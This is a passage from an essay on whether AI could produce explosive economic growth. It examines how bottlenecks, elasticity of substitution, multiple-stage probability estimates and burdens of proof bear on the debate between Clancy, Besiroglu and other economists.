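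Trammell also questions whether a single measure of output can describe growth from new products. An economy that produced only horses could not match what a middle-class American enjoys today, however many horses it had. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing existing tasks but keep the list of tasks fixed. AI might therefore invent new products that improve people's lives more than the ceiling suggests, although those products could have their own bottlenecks.

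### Small inputs with large effects

Hulten's theorem, published in 1978, offers a simple way to compare bottlenecks. In an efficient economy, a small improvement in an industry's productivity raises output in proportion to the industry's sales. If oil sales equal 2% of GDP, a 1% improvement in the oil industry's productivity raises GDP by about 0.02%. You can calculate this without knowing σ, the elasticity of substitution.

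Economists use the theorem to forecast the effects of AI. For his 2024 forecast, Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving. Jones and Tonetti report the result as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data and got 0.7 points. The theorem suits these forecasts because they concern modest savings, but it is of little use for forecasting a takeoff.

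Oil shows why. According to Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017), rapid increases in oil prices came before almost all American recessions and seemed to do more damage than the sector's small size would suggest. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) extended Hulten's theorem to large changes, where σ and the links between industries do matter. This correction almost tripled the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

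The production function shows how this happens. Suppose an input takes 2% of spending and σ is 0.3:

| Change in the amount of the input | Change in output if the effect stayed proportional | Change in output with a σ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% less | −1.8% | −51% |
| 50% less | −1.0% | −3.3% |
| 1% less | −0.02% | −0.02% |
| Twice as much | +2.0% | +0.7% |
| Unlimited | No limit | +0.9% |

The simple estimate is accurate for very small changes, but for large ones it overstates the gain from having more and badly understates the loss from having less. This is why infinite software could be worth less than 1% of output even though losing most existing software would be a catastrophe. Jones similarly argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because a hacker needs to damage only one important link.

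A bottleneck can have the same effect even if its supply doesn't fall. If every other input grew tenfold while this one stayed fixed, it would be as scarce relative to the others as if 90% of it had disappeared, and output would rise 4.9-fold instead of tenfold. Baqaee and Farhi find that a slower version of this happened in the United States between 1948 and 2014. Spending shifted toward sectors where productivity grew slowly, which reduced total productivity growth over the period by 20 percentage points, or roughly 0.3 points a year.

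A small share of spending is therefore weak evidence that an input will stay unimportant. If the supply of this 2% input never grew, output could rise to only 5.3 times its present level with a σ of 0.3, but to about 9,200 times with a σ of 0.7.

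## Adding up a long list of constraints, including those nobody has named

An input that takes 2% of spending can severely limit output once everything else is plentiful, and an economy has many such inputs. In a debate with Besiroglu, Clancy argues that the obstacles to explosive growth matter because of "their accumulation", and doesn't claim that any single one would stop it. Material shortages would hinder some sectors, while slow experiments, missing data or regulation would hinder others. Clancy expects a few sectors to face no serious obstacle, but thinks they would then shrink as a share of GDP, as in Baumol's argument.

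If Clancy is right, an optimist could be right that each constraint on the list is minor by itself and still be wrong about their combined effect. Whether that effect is large depends on how each constraint limits output.

### How constraints combine

Some obstacles, such as licensing rules or a preference for human judges, reserve tasks for people. The ceiling on output depends on the total share of tasks reserved, not on the number of obstacles. Ten rules that each reserve a different 1% of tasks have the same effect as one rule that reserves 10%. Obstacles can also reserve the same tasks. If the law requires human judges and the public wants them anyway, repealing the law would not raise the ceiling.

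In a model by Erdil and Besiroglu, if displaced workers can move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling is (1/f)<sup>1/(1 − σ)</sup> times the starting level, where f is the share of tasks that remain. The table uses a σ of 0.3 and assumes the change takes ten years.

| Obstacles | Remaining tasks | Output, as a multiple of its starting level | Average growth over the ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that protects 10% of tasks | 10% | 27 | 39% a year |
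| Two that protect 10% each, with no overlap | 20% | 10 | 26% a year |
| Three that protect 10% each, with no overlap | 30% | 5.6 | 19% a year |
| Three that all protect the same 10% | 10% | 27 | 39% a year |

Any one of these obstacles would leave growth above the 30% threshold, but two that protect different tasks would bring it below. Clancy's argument can work in that case.

Delays add up when each step has to wait for the one before, as in the drug example, but not when the steps can overlap. Suppose a factory needs a permit that takes two years, a grid connection that takes four, and machines that take three to arrive. If the firm can start all three at once, the factory opens after four years instead of nine, and a faster permit would not open it any sooner.

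When several limits apply to the same quantity, the tightest one sets its growth rate, so the limits don't add up. If the electricity supply lets computing grow by 40% a year and chip production lets it grow by 25%, computing grows by 25%. A third limit of 60% would change nothing, though a longer list is more likely to include a tight limit.

The constraints on Clancy's list work in different ways. Licences protect tasks, clinical trials cause delays, and scarce materials limit quantities, so we can't infer much about their combined effect from the number of entries.

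### The chance that at least one obstacle is decisive

Suppose ten obstacles each have a 10% chance of being severe enough to prevent explosive growth on their own. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. The same calculation gives Davidson's ten research approaches a 65% chance of at least one success.

Obstacles to AI-driven growth are probably not independent. If ten obstacles each had a 10% chance of holding, but all of them would hold only in a world where AI is disappointing at solving problems, they would hold or fail together, and the chance that at least one holds would still be just 10%.

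The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI disappoints, and that each obstacle has a 42% chance of being decisive if it does and a 2% chance if AI does well. Each obstacle still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one is decisive is now about 35%. If the first obstacle proves decisive, the chance for each of the others rises from 10% to 36%, and if it doesn't, their chance falls to 7%.

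Both sides of the debate believe in a shared cause of this kind. Erdil and Besiroglu think the most important one is how much large numbers of capable AIs can achieve by working on problems in parallel. Clancy points out that Besiroglu's replies about regulation assume AI will be valuable enough to change politics, so they would also fail if AI got stuck on something else, such as gathering data.

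However, none of these percentages measures the combined effect of several obstacles. In the table above, no single obstacle could prevent explosive growth, so the chance that at least one is decisive would be zero, yet two of them together are enough to prevent it. A forecaster who rates obstacles one at a time will miss this combined effect.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Clancy also argues that explosive growth is possible, but that most of the ways the unknowns could turn out probably don't lead to it. Arguments of this form can make almost anything look unlikely. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains it with an election forecast.

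In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% when multiplied together. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

Arbital describes several ways in which such estimates go wrong:

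- The probability for each stage should assume that all the earlier ones went well. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, and people find it hard to revise their beliefs enough for a success they have only imagined.
- Some stages may be unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver listed as the sixth.
- People are reluctant to give probabilities near 100%. Twenty stages at 95% each multiply to only 36%.
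- Someone who wants a low answer can keep adding stages.

Yudkowsky calls the whole approach a "doomed methodology". He had used as a bad example Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had already made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and saw only one realistic route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would justify signing up. Businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive stages to predict how many visitors will become customers, and they do better than by guessing the total. Kaufman adds that two examples aren't enough to show whether the method usually fails.

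Kaufman is right that multiplying properly conditional probabilities always gives the correct answer. Listing the stages can even correct an opposite bias. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman report that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They describe an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, rather than on a single draw with a 50% chance. People start from the 90% and don't adjust far enough.

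Someone who judges a plan as a whole may therefore be too optimistic, while someone who multiplies many cautious estimates may be too pessimistic. The most important question is whether every stage is necessary. Clancy ends the debate by asking whether AI could learn from parallel experiments, design better ones, or replace some with simulations. Clancy also asks whether AI's benefits would persuade governments to change their rules, and whether AI would weaken workers' political power to keep those rules.

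If each of the five answers had an independent 50% chance of being yes, and explosive growth needed all five, the chance of explosive growth would be 3%. But the first three are alternative ways around slow experiments, and the last two are alternative ways around regulation. If explosive growth needed only one yes from each group, its chance would be 66%. If the answers were instead all yes or all no, depending on how powerful AI turns out to be, its chance would be 50%.

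Optimists can make a similar mistake in the other direction when they count ways around an obstacle. Ten independent workarounds with a 30% chance each give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all ten are ways to shorten drug trials, and none helps unless regulators accept a new kind of evidence, the chance that any succeeds is at most the chance that regulators accept it. A workaround can also succeed but remove only part of the obstacle. If a simulation replaces one experiment in five, researchers still have to run the other four.

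### How the length of a list affects judgement

Even people with no stake in the answer judge long and short lists differently. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Its seven main branches included the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch.

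People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should therefore have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics did better, but raised their estimates by only about half as much as they should have. People also gave a branch more weight when the diagram split it in two, although the split added no new ways for a car to fail.

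Tversky and Derek Koehler's explanation in *Support Theory* (1994) is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves, and that a more detailed description usually seems more likely. "Death in an accident" covers the same deaths as "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident", but it brings fewer examples to mind.

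In one experiment, students put the chance that a death had natural causes at 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the estimate rose from 32% to 53%. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so judging causes separately made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate.

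Expertise doesn't remove the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and colleagues described a woman with abdominal pain to doctors. Those who saw two possible diagnoses gave "none of the above" a 50% chance. Those who saw three additional diagnoses gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%.

A list of bottlenecks can lead readers to underestimate or overestimate their combined effect. Readers who see energy, regulation and "anything else" will probably give too little weight to "anything else", but they will probably give fifty named obstacles more total weight than the same fifty grouped under a few headings. Naming ways round an obstacle makes it seem less of a limit, because *Support Theory* also found that spelling out the alternatives to a hypothesis makes it seem less likely. Either side can therefore make its case look stronger by writing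 a longer list, even when the economic facts are the same.

A forecaster can check for this by estimating the total under a few broad headings, estimating it again from the detailed list, and explaining any gap. The gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. Kaufman's first attempt at the cryonics estimate had so many "other" categories that they implied a 75% chance of failure from unnamed problems alone. Kaufman later decided this was a mistake.

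### Obstacles that nobody has named

Clancy suspects that the real list is much longer than the one in the debate, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of Erdil and Besiroglu's review, concedes that some factor they did not consider might limit growth. A forecaster can't examine such a factor directly, but can look at how often surprises held up similar efforts in the past. Kahneman and Tversky proposed this method, now called reference-class forecasting, in 1979. The forecaster chooses a group of similar past cases, checks how they turned out, and starts from that record before considering what is special about the new case.

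The method exists because imagining what could go wrong doesn't make forecasts realistic enough. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, they predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, and they took 56. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2002) found that nine out of ten large transport projects cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28% across all 258 projects and 45% for railways.

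Given these records, a sceptic can reasonably add time to an optimist's schedule without saying what will go wrong. If the ten-year transition with 10% of tasks remaining took 16 years instead, an overrun similar to the students', average growth would fall from 39% to 23% a year. That is below the threshold for explosive growth, though still several times faster than modern growth.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied finished projects, so their figures can't show how often an obstacle stops a project for good. A sceptic therefore can't use them to assume that the transition will never happen. Promoters also have reasons to make a railway look cheap, and AI forecasters may have different incentives. If past forecasts had mostly predicted slower AI progress than occurred, the same method would require shortening the schedule.

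The choice of reference class often decides the answer. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with earlier accelerations of growth. By their account, growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, or 1.5 factors of ten, and one new bottleneck appeared along the way, when population could no longer keep up. Explosive growth requires one more factor of ten. A version of Laplace's rule, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before, then gives

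1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40%

as the chance that a new bottleneck appears first. If growth rates have instead risen a hundredfold, as Davidson's figures imply, the answer is 33%. If a historian counted two bottlenecks in the original range instead of one, it would be 64%. A rule that depends on a single past event can't be precise, but it does show that an unnamed bottleneck deserves a substantial probability.

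Erdil and Besiroglu settle on a figure well below 40% because the candidates they examined, such as land and energy, seemed to leave plenty of room for growth. That is reasonable for those candidates, but less so for bottlenecks they hadn't thought of. The opposite mistake is to start from 40% and then add a separate probability for energy. This counts energy twice, because the historical record behind the 40% already covers bottlenecks of every kind.

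### Sorting every constraint under a few headings

An economy has countless possible obstacles, but they can hold back growth in only a few ways. In standard growth accounting, output grows through more inputs or higher productivity:

growth of output = (each input's cost share × its growth, added up) + productivity growth

Anything that slows growth must slow one of these terms, even if nobody has thought of it yet. With AI, the most important input is work, whether people or machines do it. A list can therefore be closed with four headings, much as growth diagnostics starts from a few reasons for low investment:

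| Heading | What the obstacle does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Leaves tasks that machines can't or may not do | Licences, poor robots, a preference for humans |
| Other inputs | Slows the growth of energy, land, materials or equipment | Scarce metals, slow factory construction |
| Productivity | Makes extra inputs add less to output | Harder research, rival advertisers who cancel each other out |
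| Measurement | Hides growth from the statistics | Free online services |

When constraints are grouped under headings, a new example can change the estimate for its heading, but it doesn't make the list longer. The forecaster still has to estimate what share of tasks will remain for people, or how fast energy can grow, and allow for causes nobody has identified. These estimates are hard to make, partly because cost shares will change a lot during a takeoff. If an estimate already leaves a quarter of tasks to people, ten more examples of licensed professions should change it only if they show that a quarter is too low.

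*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response to Erdil and Besiroglu from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, adds an obstacle missing from their review, consumers' limited time. The comedian Jay Leno owns more cars than most people could ever afford but has the same 24 hours a day in which to drive them. Although this obstacle is new to the list, it fits under an existing heading with land, because consumers' time is also an input that investment can't expand.

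### Erdil and Besiroglu's nine counterarguments

Erdil and Besiroglu made the most systematic attempt to go through such a list. They considered nine arguments against explosive growth and judged how likely each was to block it, assuming AI can do most or all of the work people do. On their scale, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33% chance and "very unlikely" means 1 to 10%.

| Counterargument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
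|---|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI | 10–33% | The money and military power at stake would weaken the rules |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Built-up land could expand about a hundredfold, and energy use a thousandfold |
| Automation is slow | 10–33% | It should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too hard to align with what users want | 10–33% | This would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
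| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past errors in GDP were small and did not consistently understate growth |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | The number of digital workers could still grow fast |
| People prefer human-made goods | 1–10% | Output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them let investors expand the supply of labour |
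| Physics limits growth | 1–10% | Today's economy is very far from those limits |

They are right that many of these arguments lack numbers, and their figure for land shows why numbers are useful. If output can grow only a hundredfold before land runs out, growth of 30% a year could still last about 17.5 years.

The probabilities are less rigorous because they are judgements rather than model outputs. The review also reaches different verdicts on similar cases. In discussing alignment, Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth might well be blocked if a quarter of tasks stay human and σ is about a third. In discussing human preferences, they use the same values to argue that growth could still be explosive. Both can be true, since an eightfold rise in output is explosive if it takes eight years but not if it takes thirty. But the verdict then depends on how fast output rises, not on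 why the tasks stay human.

The combined effect of the nine ratings depends heavily on whether the arguments share a cause. If the arguments are independent and each rating is at the middle of its range, the chance that at least one blocks explosive growth is 76%. If they all held or failed together, that chance would be about 22%. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against assuming independence, and their own estimate of even odds lies between these two results. They consider any estimate of the chance of explosive growth below 20% unreasonably low, which excludes nearly all of Clancy's range of 10 to 20%. Yet if the arguments are independent and each rating is at the top of their own range, the chance of explosive growth is only 9%, so someone could accept every rating in the table and still agree with Clancy's estimate.

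The nine ratings also leave out obstacles that are harmless alone but serious together. In Erdil and Besiroglu's main model, growth keeps accelerating only if d + r is greater than one. The term d measures how much output rises when investors expand every input they can. Doubling those inputs doubles output if d is 1, but raises it by only 60% if d is 0.68. The term r measures how strongly research spending raises productivity, and Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 from American data. The Foundation for American Innovation expects r to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough.

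If r fell to 0.2 while d stayed at 1, the sum would be 1.2 and growth would still accelerate. If scarce land and materials instead reduced d to 0.75 while r stayed at 0.32, the sum would be 1.07 and growth would also accelerate. But if both happened, the sum would be 0.95 and the acceleration would eventually stop, although a rapid increase in digital workers could still cause explosive growth before then.

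## Who has to prove what

A burden of proof is a rule about which side of a dispute must supply evidence, and what to conclude if neither does. It applies when, for example, an optimist says that AI will find a substitute for a scarce metal, a sceptic says that it won't, and neither has any evidence. The rule matters more as a list of bottlenecks gets longer. Sceptics can win by adding entries if optimists have to rebut every one, but if sceptics have to prove every entry, optimists can win by demanding evidence about machines that nobody has built yet.

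### Five accounts of the burden of proof

Most modern accounts of the burden of proof start from Richard Whately, a nineteenth-century archbishop and logician. In *Elements of Rhetoric*, Whately says that a claim has a presumption in its favour if it stands until someone gives a good enough reason against it, which puts the burden of proof on the other side. A presumed claim need not be probable. Courts, for example, presume that defendants are innocent without believing that most of them are. Whately gives a presumption to existing institutions and prevailing opinions, so anyone who challenges them has to make the case.

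This gives sceptics the easier job, because most economists expect growth to stay fairly steady. But Whately also warns against studying the objections to a view before the arguments for it, because a true view can face many plausible objections that are hard to answer. He quotes Samuel Johnson, who said that there were objections to space being full of matter and objections to its being empty, yet one of the two had to be true. A long list of unanswered objections is therefore not enough to reject explosive growth.

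The philosopher Alfred Sidgwick objected in 1884 that everyday arguments have no judge to decide which side has the presumption in its favor, as Godden and Walton (2007) recount in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*. People who ignore their burden of proof face no penalty, except that their claim stays untested and their audience unconvinced. The lack of a judge is a problem in debates about bottlenecks to AI-driven growth, since economists and AI researchers may each regard their own view as the prevailing one.

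Lawyers distinguish two burdens, as Walton and Macagno (2010) explain in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*. The burden of persuasion stays with one side for the whole trial, and that side loses if the jury remains in doubt. The burden of production requires a party to offer some evidence on a particular issue, and it can shift between the sides. Walton and Macagno also separate arguments in which both sides defend a claim from arguments in which one side only casts doubt. A sceptic who says that nobody has shown explosive growth to be likely is only casting doubt, but one who puts its chance at 10% has made a claim and needs evidence for it.

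Questions can also shift the burden of proof in conversation, as Godden and Walton (2007) describe in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*. If a sceptic asks whether the optimist has thought about rare earths, the optimist has to answer, but a short answer may be enough. The sceptic must then show what is wrong with it. A question that implies an objection, such as "Isn't there far too little of this metal?", contains a claim, so the sceptic needs evidence for it from the start.

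Sometimes a lack of evidence is informative. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines a thorough FBI investigation that finds no evidence that Bob is a Soviet spy. The investigators can reasonably conclude, for now, that he isn't one. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, use probability to explain why some arguments of this kind are good. They consider the bad examples in textbooks weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, extend the approach to other supposed fallacies and say the strength of these arguments depends on their content.

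Suppose there is a 40% chance that a decisive bottleneck exists. If a careful search would find it 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to 17%. If a quick search would find it only 10% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 37.5%.

The same arithmetic applies when someone adds an obstacle to the list. Suppose a sceptic would name another obstacle 95% of the time if growth were going to be blocked, and 90% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the obstacle named should then raise the estimated chance of blocked growth from 50% to only 51%. Evidence that the obstacle is hard to overcome could raise it much more.

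In *Burden of Proof*, the legal economist Kaplow (2012) asks how strong the evidence should have to be. American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than false, and Kaplow finds surprisingly little justification for that threshold. Doctors compare how much a treatment would help a sick patient with how much it would harm a healthy one, so they may treat a disease that is less than 50% likely. Kaplow thinks the law should likewise consider the consequences of both accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one.

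Applied to a growing list, the five accounts give different rulings:

| Account | A sceptic adds another obstacle | An optimist adds another way round |
|---|---|---|
| Whately | The sceptic need not add any while steady growth has the presumption | It answers an objection, but the optimist still has to make a positive case |
| Legal burdens | The optimist can ignore it until the sceptic offers some evidence | It needs evidence too, and the optimist loses if the audience stays in doubt |
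| Godden and Walton | The optimist owes an answer, and the sceptic must then show why the answer fails | The sceptic can question it, and the optimist must reply |
| Hahn and Oaksford | It counts only as far as it is more likely to come up if growth will be blocked | It counts only as far as it is more likely to come up if growth will not be blocked |
| Kaplow | It matters if it changes which action is best | It matters if it changes which action is best |

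The Bayesian account suits forecasting best, because a forecaster, unlike a court, can stop at a probability such as 35% without reaching a verdict. Hahn and Oaksford argue that theorists were too quick to apply the legal idea of burden of proof to everyday argument. Walton and Macagno reply that any argument needs some agreement about what each side has to establish. Both points seem right, because a forecaster needs no verdict but still has to start from some probability, and the two sides start from different ones.

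### Two rival defaults

Clancy starts from the growth in American income per person, which stayed steady at 2% a year through electrification, the rise of the chemical industry and computers. The economist Benjamin Jones, in a review of Davidson's report, adds that the number of calculations a dollar can buy has risen by over 30% a year, yet American productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. The data for this record are good, and it includes several technologies that people expected to change everything.

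It covers only one country, though, and growth can be steady even while its causes change. The Foundation for American Innovation cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity halves every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the country has to double its research effort in that time, which means about 14 times as much research after 50 years. So the 2% default depends on a growing supply of researchers, which AI could affect more than any earlier technology did.

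Economists also disagree about what continuing the historical trend would look like. Thomas Philippon, whom the Foundation for American Innovation cites, found that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, not a constant percentage. In the American data, this amount changed only once in 130 years, around 1930, after electricity had spread. If an economy adds the equivalent of 2% of today's output every year, its growth rate falls to 1% after 50 years. On this view, AI might increase the yearly amount, but the growth rate would then start falling again.

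Besiroglu starts from a much longer history, in which farming societies probably grew faster than hunter-gatherers and industrial societies grew faster still. Kremer, who devised the O-ring model, found in a separate 1993 paper that for most of history the world's population grew faster as it got larger, as one would expect from the feedback loop between people and ideas. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson divided history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, with the economy growing roughly a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another jump of that size would make output double within weeks. In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smoother curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and the median projection reached infinity in 2047.

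Infinite output is impossible, and the ancient data behind these projections are poor. Income per person changed little before 1500, so estimates of ancient output mostly reflect guesses about population. Benjamin Jones is nevertheless certain that growth accelerated, based on an argument by the economist Lant Pritchett. Americans now earn about 100 times what a person needs to survive. At 2% a year, income takes about 233 years to rise a hundredfold. If growth had always been that fast, Americans before the late eighteenth century would have been too poor to stay alive. The argument doesn't show whether growth sped up gradually, as in Roodman's curve, or jumped in the nineteenth century.

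Benjamin Jones also doubts that a past tenfold rise in the growth rate, from 0.3% to 3%, makes another tenfold rise, to 30%, plausible. If ancient growth was really 0.03%, the past rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the rise was infinite. History reliably shows only that growth can increase by about three percentage points, and reaching 30% would take another 27 points.

Davidson accepts that the ratio depends on uncertain data, but replies by imagining a debate in 1600. An economist who knew only that growth had risen from 0.03% to 0.3% could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. Davidson suggests counting only growth rates that societies kept up for several doublings of output, which would rule out using zero. The argument is a good answer to someone who calls 30% growth absurd, but, as Davidson says, it doesn't show that such growth is possible.

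Besiroglu also points to double-digit growth in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. China's output grew by about 10% a year for three decades after 1978, a roughly 17-fold increase. But these countries could copy technology richer ones had already developed, and Clancy notes that a sudden influx of intelligence did not cause their booms. Their growth is better evidence of how fast an economy can build factories and power stations than of how fast researchers can make discoveries.

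Catch-up growth could still account for part of a takeoff. Davidson calculates that if everyone came to consume as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold. At 30% growth a year, this would take 18 years. Benjamin Jones objects that poor countries already leave much existing technology unused, largely because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights. Davidson answers that they also lack skilled workers, which AI could supply.

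Neither history justifies a starting probability near zero or near one. The American record is the better guide if AI, like earlier machines, leaves many tasks to people. The longer record is more relevant if AI can expand the supply of workers and researchers as population growth once did. Choosing a default therefore requires a view on which of these is more likely, and the list of bottlenecks is about the same question.

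### Besiroglu's three conditions

For resources such as rare earths, Besiroglu proposes a specific burden of proof. Anyone who says that a shortage will seriously limit growth has to show that:

- the resource is vital to the economy;
- a substitute would be extremely hard to find, even with much better technology;
- even an enormous effort could not raise the supply by, say, a factor of ten.

These conditions would screen out many weak arguments, such as those that mention only a metal's current price. But the third condition needs a time limit. If miners could raise a metal's supply tenfold in 30 years, supply would grow by 8% a year. If output needed the metal in fixed proportion, output couldn't keep growing faster than that, yet the metal would fail Besiroglu's test for a bottleneck.

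The factor of ten also matters because it is enough for a decade of 20% annual growth, the threshold in the debate, but not for a decade at 30%. Output would rise 6.2-fold in the first case and 13.8-fold in the second.

The second condition is harder to defend because it requires sceptics to prove something about technology that nobody has invented. Clancy replies that the ways round the obstacles are "pretty speculative" as well. If neither side has evidence about a substitute, the question remains open. Both could improve their estimates by checking how often past shortages led to substitutes and whether the product depends on a property that only this metal has.

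The conditions fit poorly when a constraint is not a resource. Benjamin Jones imagines an AI that needs a bigger Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, to choose between its theories. Physicists would have to wait years for the result, and it makes little sense to ask whether the supply of a delay could rise tenfold. A legislature could repeal a licensing rule in a day or keep it for fifty years, so the relevant evidence is political. A preference for human musicians would fail the first condition because concerts are not vital. Some spending could still go to people because of that preference, and many such preferences could add up.

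It would be fairer to ask how much output or progress depends on the constraint, what else could do the same job, and how quickly the constraint could ease. These questions apply to a metal, a clinical trial or a law, but the answers will be much less certain for the law.

### Whether it takes a model to beat a model

Clancy distrusts growth models outside the range of past experience, because simplifications that make little difference under ordinary conditions could matter a great deal at 20% growth. The Foundation for American Innovation gives an example from a simple model in which α measures how strongly output responds to extra capital. If α is slightly below one, growth eventually fades, but if it is slightly above one, output accelerates towards infinity. The foundation also quotes the economist David Deming's summary of research on why some countries are richer than others, which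 is that workers' skills explain "somewhere between 0 and 100 percent" of the differences, depending on the assumptions.

Clancy connects this distrust to doubts about AI itself. If pure reasoning can't accurately predict a transformed economy, then far greater intelligence is a less powerful tool for changing the world, and AI may change it less than its enthusiasts expect. The connection is weaker than it looks, because AI could also run experiments and learn from the results.

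Distrusting models doesn't mean that explosive growth is unlikely, either. Clancy thinks they suggest growth will be faster but don't show how much faster. Putting the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20% requires other evidence, such as the American growth record or the list of bottlenecks.

Economists sometimes answer critics with "It takes a model to beat a model". Coey quotes this after suggesting several ways to make Jones and Tonetti's model more realistic about AI, so the demand can be awkward for optimists too. It is reasonable to ask anyone with a rival forecast for a model, because a model makes the disagreement easier to locate. For instance, Benjamin Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would rise fourfold.

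If no workers change jobs, these answers correspond to σ values of about 0.37 and 0.67. The two can now argue about the value of σ instead of about bottlenecks in general. Published estimates of σ support Jones's value.

The saying is unfair to critics who claim only that a model is unreliable, because they can notice that it leaves out something important without being able to build a better one. Their criticism should make people less confident in the model's forecast, but it gives them no reason to believe the opposite forecast.

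### The same terms for both sides

Instead of deciding who has to go first, the two sides could agree to meet the same requirements. Anyone who names a constraint would state how it works, how large its effect is, when it will matter, and what observation would make them withdraw it. Anyone who names a way round it would do the same. Here is how that might look for a metal used in robot motors, with invented figures:

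| Requirement | Constraint: too little metal | Way round: a new magnet |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Each motor needs the metal, and new mines take years to open | AI searches for alloys that need less of it, and engineers test the best ones |
| Size | The metal supply can grow by only 8% a year | Each motor needs 90% less metal |
| Date | The shortage starts in 2032 | Factories use the new magnet by 2032 |
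| Reason to withdraw it | Robot production grows by 30% a year until 2035 without the metal becoming scarce | No alloy has passed durability tests by 2031 |

Both claims could be true once they are given numbers. If the new magnet used 90% less of the metal, the same supply would be enough for ten times as many motors. But if robot production grew by 30% a year and the metal supply by 8%, the shortage would return after about 12 years. The magnet would therefore allow a long period of explosive growth in robots without removing the limit.

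In a forecast, an optimist who answers an obstacle by suggesting a possible way around it needs at least a rough estimate of how likely it is to work, because a possibility with no probability attached does little to answer the obstacle. Optimists might object that they are only suggesting possibilities, so they shouldn't have to prove anything. When people are deciding what to do, the prevailing view among theorists of argument is that only someone who recommends an option has a burden of proof, but *Burdens of Proposing* argues that someone who merely proposes one has a burden as well.

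A better objection from sceptics is that counting only fully described constraints would leave out obstacles nobody has named yet, so forecasters need a separate allowance for those. If they base it on past projects whose records already include the solutions people improvised, nobody should count those solutions again.

Shared requirements also help to judge whether someone has moved the goalposts. The charge is fair against a sceptic who says that rare earths alone will prevent explosive growth, then switches to licences once someone answers that point. It is less fair against Clancy, who said in the debate that no single obstacle would be enough. Each convincing answer to an obstacle should still lower Clancy's estimate of the combined effect, unless that obstacle contributed nothing to the estimate. Sceptics could show that they are making these adjustments by writing down in advance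 their overall estimate and roughly how much each obstacle contributes to it.

Optimists can also change the test after seeing the results. Clancy points out that the computing power used to train AI systems grew about 100-million-fold in a decade without speeding up economic growth. Besiroglu can fairly answer that the debate was about much more capable AI. But if optimists gave this answer after every new generation of AI, without saying which abilities would be enough to speed up growth, growth figures could never count against their view.

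At the end of the debate, Clancy proposes that the two meet again once income per person has tripled. That would take about 55 years at 2% annual growth and about six at 20%, so how long it takes would settle much of the argument.

### Forecasts and safety policies

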